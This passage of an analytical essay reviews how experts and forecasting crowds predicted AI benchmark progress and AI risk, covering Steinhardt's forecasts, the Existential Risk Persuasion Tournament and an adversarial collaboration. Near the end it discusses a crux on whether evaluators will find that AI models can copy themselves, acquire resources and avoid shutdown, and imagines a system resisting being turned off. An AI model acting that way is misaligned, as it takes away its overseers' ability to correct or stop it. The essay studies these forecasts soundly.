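Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of progress, including those on MATH and MMLU. His objection to how Hypermind had gathered the crowd was sensible, but the crowd's forecasts on MATH and MMLU turned out to be closer to the truth than his. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, and that he and the crowd both missed badly on two questions.

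### Three years early

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google reported that its language model Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH, compared with the crowd's forecast of 12.7%.

| Benchmark and target date | Forecast made in | Hypermind median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 2021 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% |
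| MATH, June 2025 | 2021 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which resolved on 1 January 2025. Leading models now come so close to full marks on both benchmarks that researchers need much harder tests to tell them apart.

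The 2022 results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The other two results were closer to the forecasts. Video recognition reached 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. Adversarial CIFAR-10 reached 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%, and was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than the crowd expected.

The size of the crowd's error on MATH in 2022 depended on the day Google happened to publish Minerva, which Steinhardt later described as raising the record from 7% to 50%. If Google had published one day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

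The forecasts look bad when read as dates, even without the coincidence. A record can only rise, so a median forecast of 52% for June 2025 implies a median date of June 2025 for reaching 52%. Interpolating between the crowd's figures for 2024 and 2025 gives a median date of about the end of May 2025 for reaching 50.3%. Google reached that score three years earlier. The crowd had expected it to take about 45 months from August 2021, and it took just over 10.

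### What full deference could have gained him

Steinhardt was right to move towards the crowd's forecasts on MATH and MMLU. Those forecasts predicted faster progress than he had expected, but actual progress was much faster still, so even adopting them outright would have left him with large errors.

Without Steinhardt's prior, we can't calculate exactly how much the crowd's forecasts improved his own, but we can set an upper limit. No sensible forecast for June 2022 could have been below the existing MATH record of 6.9%. Someone who expected no progress and then adopted the crowd's 12.7% would have reduced their error from 43.4 percentage points to 37.6. On MMLU, where the record was about 50%, the same switch would have reduced it from about 18 points to 10. The gain is largest for MATH in 2025, where the error measured against the 94.8% falls roughly by half, from about 88 points to 43.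 Steinhardt presumably expected some progress, so he had less to gain.

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and interest in AI. Its members used Elicit, so they were not bound by Hypermind's limits on how wide a forecast could be. They put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the MATH record in 2026, so their median for 2026 was below what Hypermind's crowd expected for 2025. If Steinhardt had seen only Samotsvety's forecast, he would probably have updated less, even though he had more reason to trust it than Hypermind's.

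### When the expert and the crowd make the same mistake

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless or badly paid, or whether the platform had limited them. Those problems can't explain Samotsvety's forecast. Lifland thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface, though he thought the interface might explain the miss on MMLU. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really had been surprising.

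The forecasters and Steinhardt had probably relied on much of the same evidence. His group had released MATH, and the paper introducing it reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and warned that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was a reasonable description of the problem. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt notes that the largest version of Minerva scored only 7 points higher than one about a ninth of its size, whereas generating many solutions and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. People misjudged how soon researchers would find such methods and combine them.

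A researcher who finds that she and a crowd were both too pessimistic should therefore not treat their earlier agreement as two independent opinions. She should also count the misses on MATH and MMLU as closer to one surprise than two, since better language models raised scores on both.

It is less clear how far she should correct her next forecast. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 results argued that the original forecasts should mainly have been wider, noting that researchers had tried only a few models on MATH and that the record on another benchmark, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. A wider forecast allows for fast progress without assuming that the last surprise will repeat. Extending MATH's rate of improvement for another year would have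 given a forecast of 85.1% for June 2023, which was more than 15 points too high.

### From 71% to 73%

Steinhardt's second round of updating is much better documented. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group forecasting MATH and MMLU results for June 2023, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He estimated 71% accuracy on MATH in two ways, first by assuming that progress would continue at about 60% of its earlier pace, and then by adding up likely technical improvements. He listed his past underestimates as a reason to go higher, so this forecast reflected what he had learned from the 2022 results.

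He then compared his forecast with the Metaculus Community Prediction, which had a median of 74%, and raised his own median from 71% to 73%, a weight of advice of two thirds. Other parts of his distribution moved further, with the 80th percentile rising from 80% to 84%. On MMLU, he left his median at 82% because he judged it close enough to the Community Prediction.

This is a rare case of an AI expert recording a forecast, looking at a platform's, and recording the revision. But the gap was only three points, so the revision was easy to make, and he had chosen which platform to follow. Hypermind's median for MATH was 64.1%. He remarked on the difference but did not move towards Hypermind's figure, perhaps because its forecasters had just missed so badly.

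The result was 69.6%, so following Metaculus made his forecast slightly less accurate. The average of the two platforms, 69.05%, would have been almost exactly right. On MMLU, ignoring Hypermind's median of 72.5% helped him, because the result was 86.4%. He had pointed out that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score about 74%, which gave him a specific reason to think the crowd had missed something, whereas in 2021 he had no such reason.

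For 2024 and 2025, which he hadn't studied, Steinhardt treated Metaculus's forecasts as an approximation to what he "would" believe after more thought, which is close to what Ought had wanted Shah to do. Metaculus's median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. The record had passed that by January, so Metaculus still underestimated the pace of progress, though by far less than Hypermind's forecasters had in 2021.

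### How he changed his mind about experts

In 2022 Steinhardt thought that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd. He had little evidence for this, as no researchers had registered forecasts that he could check. But he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

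A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt partly reversed this view. He ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. He suggested that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better than those who don't, and that people try harder when they have to give numbers and can win money. His earlier impression had come from hallway conversations. By the same reasoning, his unrecorded view of MATH in 2021 may have been a poor guide to what he would have forecast after an hour's work, and some of his "big update" may have come from thinking about the question carefully for the first time.

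By then the forecasts were also no longer independent of him. Hypermind's 2023 questions stayed open for about a month after he published his own predictions, and at least one participant in the tournament cited his blog as a warning not to underestimate progress. When an expert publishes his reasoning and later consults a platform, its forecasts may partly reflect that reasoning.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

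Steinhardt's posts record how his expectations for benchmarks and AI progress changed over four years, but they don't give a date for AGI. One reader recalled him once arguing that AGI was 80 years away, and asked after the 2022 results whether he still thought so. A larger-than-expected jump on a mathematics test doesn't answer that question, because someone can accept the result and still think that AGI mostly requires other things.

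Other readers disagreed about how much to infer. One argued that because the forecasts had underestimated progress, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Another replied that a few benchmarks shouldn't change anyone's timeline much, and cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions that had found weak evidence that users expected more progress than occurred. But the second reader thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that analysis.

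Steinhardt is also an unusual expert to generalize from, because he sought out the forecasts and later practised forecasting in public and graded himself. Researchers who would never commission such forecasts may give them much less weight.

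## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: four months of exchange

Steinhardt saw Hypermind's forecasts with almost no reasoning attached, but the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could read each other's reasons and argue back. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The core questions were about the probability of global disasters, including ones caused by AI. Another 45 shorter-run questions covered subjects such as AI progress and spending on the largest training runs. AI timelines were a small part of the tournament, and there is less evidence on how participants' forecasts of them changed.

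### From working alone to mixed teams

The experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published an interview with Karger, a research director at the institute, who described four stages:

| Stage | How participants worked | What superforecasters and experts could see of each other's views |
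|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | Nothing from inside the tournament |
| 2 | In separate teams of superforecasters and of experts | Nothing from inside the tournament |
| 3 | In mixed teams | The forecasts and reasons of teammates from the other group |
| 4 | In mixed teams | The forecasts of other teams as well |

At every stage, the organisers asked for explanations as well as numbers. Karger thinks the participants wrote more than five million words.

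The separation in the first two stages was incomplete, because the background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and one was 10%. So before meeting any researchers who were worried about the risk, a superforecaster could already have a fair idea of their views.

In their recruitment notice, the organisers offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours' work a week. They rewarded accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon, and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. A participant could therefore win a prize for persuading a teammate, but the teammate gained only if changing her forecast improved her own scores.

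### Where the two groups finished

In the table, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction means a human population below 5,000. In rows about a single human-made threat, the experts are those who study that threat.

| Final median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 6% | 1% |
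| Catastrophe by 2100, from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction by 2100, from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100, from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction by 2100, from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |
| Date of advanced AI (the four-part test) | 2046 | 2060 |
| Date by which AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| A year of more than 15% global growth by 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |

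Discussion did little to narrow the disagreements about risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The experts were more pessimistic about events that had never happened. Despite very different starting points, the groups agreed on the risk from natural causes, which people can estimate from the geological and astronomical record.

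The movement on timelines is harder to establish. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had given both early and late forecasts on the shorter-run questions to measure convergence, and he called this a flaw in the project. He was answering a question about economic growth before 2100, so his answer probably covers the timeline questions too. During the tournament, the superforecasters' forecasts of the date of advanced AI became less spread out, while the AI experts' became more spread out. But people answered more of the questions as the months passed, so some of the change could have come from new answers rather than revised ones.

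The difference in timelines explains little of the disagreement about extinction. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 if AGI existed by 2070. The same people's median without that assumption was 0.225%. The AI experts' medians were 6% with the assumption and 2% without it. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold.

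Suppose the superforecasters had adopted the AI experts' timeline outright. They gave 13% to AGI by 2070, and the AI experts gave 20%. If x is the superforecasters' probability of extinction without AGI by 2070, then

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × x

which makes x about 0.11%. With the experts' 20% in place of the 13%, the total becomes

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11% ≈ 0.29%

This is still far from the experts' 2%. The calculation uses a group's medians as if they were one person's beliefs and leaves out how long before 2070 AGI arrives, but the gap is too large for either simplification to explain most of it. Karger thinks the groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about whether it would be dangerous and whether governments would intervene.

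### Predicting the other group's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring in the tournament worked roughly as follows:

1. Each participant gave her own forecast.
2. She also predicted the superforecasters' forecast and the experts' forecast.
3. The organisers compared her two predictions with what each group had actually said.
4. She earned a better score the closer her predictions were.

The median forecast of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Suppose an invented participant, Ana, believes the risk is 10% but predicts medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. Another invented participant, Ben, believes the risk is 0.4% and predicts medians of 0.4% and 1%. A simple measure of the error in each prediction is the absolute value of ln(prediction/actual), which treats a prediction twice as large as the actual median as equally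 bad as one half as large.

Ana: |ln(0.5/0.38)| + |ln(4/3)| = 0.27 + 0.29 = 0.56

Ben: |ln(0.4/0.38)| + |ln(1/3)| = 0.05 + 1.10 = 1.15

Ana wins, although her own belief of 10% is far from both medians. The calculation doesn't use that belief, so the method gives her a reason to learn what other people think without requiring her to change her own mind.

Superforecasters scored better than experts overall. Hadshar attributes this to their better predictions of fellow superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters predicted the experts' views about as well as the experts themselves did, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to predict expert opinion. However, this was an easier test than the Foretold experiment, because by the third stage participants could read some of the experts' forecasts on their own team's pages.

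In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Karger and colleagues also found that people strongly convinced of the risk from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

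Among the experts, this pattern could come from people assuming that others think as they do. If everyone predicted their own number for both groups, anyone between 0.38% and 3% would have a total error of ln(3/0.38) = 2.07 on the measure above, while someone at 10% would have an error of 4.47. About half of the AI experts were above 3%, so the more worried experts would tend to score worse. Among superforecasters, the more worried half would have scored better under the same assumption, because they were closer to the experts. But the best-scoring superforecasters were less worried than their group, so something else must have helped them, perhaps more careful thought or better knowledge of their colleagues.

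Only careful thought would be a reason to trust their view of AI. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts for 2100.

### Why so few minds changed

Many participants had lost energy by the time they met the other group. A commenter on the institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. One participant said that the mixed teams began after months of work and, unlike the earlier teams, had no requirement to post. Another, whose team had about a dozen mostly anonymous members, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. He said he often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten most of his reasoning.

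Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly. Scott Alexander quotes his complaint on the blog Astral Codex Ten that there were 59 questions and each person was asked to focus on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals differed from ours.

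The organisers respond to the charge of low effort with a good point, that even the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts. Karger also cites a later project in which selected optimists and pessimists each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still converged very little. More hours alone are therefore unlikely to have produced agreement. This evidence is a weaker reply to a participant who thought comment threads were the wrong format and wanted to set up calls. Dropout would also have made any movement hard to interpret, since a group's median can change when half of its members leave.

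Participants also doubted one another's competence. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Another participant said the organisers seemed to have counted him as a superforecaster, although he wasn't one. But according to the organisers, two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger describes the superforecasters as people who had made very accurate forecasts over a year or two in earlier research.

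Even someone who accepted these credentials had reasons to give the other side's views little weight. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. A superforecaster could reasonably suspect that the experts agreed with each other partly because of who had volunteered. An expert could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting elections and commodity prices, which is poor practice for predicting a technology that doesn't exist yet. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

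Karger and colleagues favour an explanation based on the lack of feedback. They argue that people seek evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who believed that AI will become dangerous only once it passes a level still some years away would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

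The lack of feedback is severe, because nobody would be left to credit the experts if humanity went extinct, and survival would barely favour the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival until then would favour the superforecasters by only 3%.

Participants may also have taken the other side's arguments into account before the tournament. An employee of the institute wrote that most of the experts already had considered views. Shah barely updated on points he had already taken into account, and a superforecaster who had read the published estimates in the background material would have had equally little reason to update on hearing them again.

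McCluskey's experience suggests this was true of only some people. One teammate found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey had less luck with superforecasters who saw recent progress as another round of hype. They knew some people expected powerful AI soon, but he couldn't get them to look closely at why. They also remembered that earlier technologies, such as the internet, had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts had predicted.

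Critics have questioned whether the forecasts were precise enough for changes in them to mean much. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but expected it to be smaller in the tournament because experts had settled opinions and superforecasters were used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the organisers had not tested it on either group. One participant, who put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the 10% in the background material.

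### Reactions to ChatGPT and to the results

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. Alexander calculated that the tournament superforecasters' estimate would rise from 2% to 5% if it changed by the same factor, but he doubted that it would change much. Responses from the few participants whom the institute contacted suggest that he was right. For them, the no-change baseline would have been a more accurate prediction than one based on how Metaculus users reacted to the same news.

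Alexander also described his own reaction to the published medians. He had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, and after some thought he lowered it to between 20% and 25%. Measured against the AI experts' 3%, his weight of advice was between

(33 − 25)/(33 − 3) = 0.27 and (33 − 20)/(33 − 3) = 0.43

Alexander felt some duty to defer, since he wanted people who deny the moon landings to defer to experts. Thinking of the participants as abstract "experts" made him want to update, but McCluskey's account of the discussions made him less willing to, because he had already heard and dismissed the arguments it described. He also joked that the participants' own refusal to defer to each other gave him permission not to defer either.

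The participant at 22% said that seeing the results had hardly affected him. He had already spent months with the people who produced them, so he learned less from the medians than Alexander did.

### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The total of 172 presumably counts each date within a question separately.) *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

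Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI achieves gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

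The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was also too low, at $35 million. Alexander cites a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before the tournament ended.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did on all of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

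### Would moving have helped?

On the four AI outcomes, superforecasters would have gained by moving towards the experts. Using the probabilities in the table, the superforecasters' average log score was −2.60 and the experts' was −1.55. If both groups had met halfway on each question, each would have scored −1.94, a gain of 0.66 for the superforecasters and a loss of 0.39 for the experts. As with Steinhardt's benchmarks, the four results were not independent. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the experts would have gained by moving towards the superforecasters.

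The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. So a participant in either group who cared only about accuracy on these questions should usually have worried less about which group was better and moved towards the combined median.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Even their combined median did only slightly better than the no-change formula, though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both formulas.

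These results do not establish which participants should have changed their estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so someone who wanted to defer to them would not have known whether to raise or lower an estimate. The next evidence on timelines will come in 2030, the first deadline for the questions about whether advanced AI exists and whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists.

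## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk: predicting one's own change of mind

The tournament left open what evidence, if any, would have changed its participants' minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up in which participants tried to answer this. They looked for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and gave numerical forecasts of how they would revise their estimates of the risk from AI if those events happened. The study is mainly about risk, but it also has some evidence on AI timelines.

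### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the two sides "skeptics" and "concerned". The organisers picked 11 skeptics who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give forecasts above 10%. The organisers began looking for them by getting recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

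The collaboration lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics also had extra preparation, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this may be the most important century and question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. Most of the effort at persuasion was therefore aimed at the skeptics.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. But one reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

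### A fifth of the gap, and little of it persuasion

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
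| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. As a ratio, the gap narrowed from 250-fold to 167-fold, and the groups contributed about equally, since the concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the skeptics' rose by a fifth. But the skeptics' mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

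Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three cited government and public responses to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Another cited how often other species had died out after humans appeared. A fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typo. The study had no control group that forecast twice without discussion, so it is unknown how much of this movement would have happened anyway.

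Adversarial collaborations in other fields also produce mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### The same century, different centuries

The two groups agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

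The groups agreed less about timelines than this suggests, because 2100 is a distant deadline. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both give 90%. The groups were far apart on whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by the nearer deadline of 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

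The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed even more about what would follow powerful AI. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The skeptics argued that AI might master most cognitive work and still leave a long tail of important tasks to people, and that robots would take longer to develop than software. They also thought people might decide against using AI widely, or find it too expensive. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

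The two groups' thousand-year forecasts were surprisingly close. The survey asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one happening by 3023, and the skeptics gave 30%. But for the years before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the skeptics gave 7.6%. Part of their disagreement about risk was therefore about timing. These long-range figures come from a single survey, so they don't show whether eight weeks of argument changed anyone's timeline.

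### Scoring a crux

For each possible crux, a participant gave three numbers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data and code, lists under the participants' aliases. They are her probability of catastrophe, her probability that the crux question would resolve "yes", and her probability of catastrophe if it did. She was not asked what she would think after a "no". The organisers calculated that from the rule that her expected posterior must equal her prior:

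P(catastrophe | no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes)] / [1 − P(yes)]

Here is an example with invented numbers. Nora puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030, and says that it would raise her estimate to 34%. If the sign doesn't appear, her estimate must be

(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.34)/0.70 = 0.14

She expects to move up 14 points with probability 0.3 or down 6 points with probability 0.7. The average size of the move, ignoring its direction, is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 points.

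Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic measure, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their own worked example matches the expected KL divergence of the new forecast from the old one. For Nora, that is

0.3 × 0.053 + 0.7 × 0.012 ≈ 0.025 nats

If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the expected divergence would be 0.50 nats, so the warning sign would give her about 5% of the information she could get. That is typical of the better cruxes in the study. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's most informative question, the median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. Picking the best of more than 30 hasty forecasts probably inflates these figures.

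Many cruxes that people argue about scored zero for the median participant in both groups, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

### The crux expected to close about one point

A second score measures whether a crux would bring two people closer together. The best crux on this score was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether leading models could be dangerous. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

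The median pair on this score were participants with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Their forecasts are 22.7 points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The organisers combined the pair's two probabilities of "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

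0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

so the crux would close about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of 1.2 points. They seem to have measured the reduction in disagreement with KL divergence, which gives 5.35%, and then applied that percentage to the 22.7 points.

Yael has no reason to expect the gap to close by even this one point. She gives a "yes" a 31.5% chance, so her expected forecast after the news is the same as her current one, 22.9%. Blake's hardly changes either, so by her estimate the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely and should therefore expect the gap to close by about 1.8 points, almost all of it from a change in Yael's forecast. The study's figure is a compromise between these two expectations. It depends on their disagreement about what METR will find, as well as on how each would react.

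A single question can bring people who disagree a lot much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that such a question is unlikely to exist, because otherwise they would already disagree less, but an invented case in the full report shows why that doesn't follow. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so learning whether it happened would settle nearly all of their disagreement. Blake and Yael, by contrast, would still be far apart after learning the answer.

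### Whose change of mind would count

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Rohin Shah, would say that their probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's own probability would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure why he should follow them later if they couldn't convince him now.

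For the skeptics, the question was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's own estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so they were partly predicting their own change of mind. The superforecasters' view would also have some influence on the concerned group, but for its median member this question was less than a fifth as informative as the one about alignment researchers.

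These answers are rare direct evidence on whether experts expect to update on other people's forecasts, though they concern risk rather than timelines. They suggest that an expert's reaction to a group's forecast depends heavily on whether she thinks the group reasons as she does. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat a trusted peer's revision as a sign of important new evidence rather than simply defer to it, but the forecasts don't show which they would do.

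### Waiting for 2030

When Yael says that a "no" from METR would lower her estimate to 19.4%, she is predicting her own future belief. The forecasters in the Foretold experiment and Ought's competition predicted someone else's. Yael knows her own reasoning far better than they knew Van Nostrand's or Shah's, but she is still predicting how she would react to a situation she hasn't faced.

Nobody seems to have compared the updates participants said they would make with the ones they actually made. Most of the cruxes have deadlines around 2030. A question such as the one about METR can resolve "yes" as soon as an evaluator reaches the required conclusion, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline passes, and most of the expected convergence between the groups comes from a "no". The question about superforecasters depends on their forecasts in 2030. One of the first questions to be settled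 either way should be whether two major powers will have been in a declared war with each other for at least a year by January 2030, since the war would have to begin by January 2029.

Even then, the comparison will be difficult. If METR finds nothing alarming, the concerned participants won't learn this all at once on 31 December 2030. They will have been adjusting their forecasts for years, partly in response to other news. The concerned group's median fell by five points during the eight-week study, more than twice the 2.2 points by which its median member's forecast would fall after a "no" from METR. If Yael later forecasts 19%, her prediction will seem correct even if a new law changed her mind.

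Participants may also have imagined different events that would make the answer "yes". One skeptic pointed out that models could have all three abilities, but only barely. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while someone who doesn't may picture one that only technically qualifies. If what happens is milder than a participant had imagined, she can reasonably update less than she said she would.

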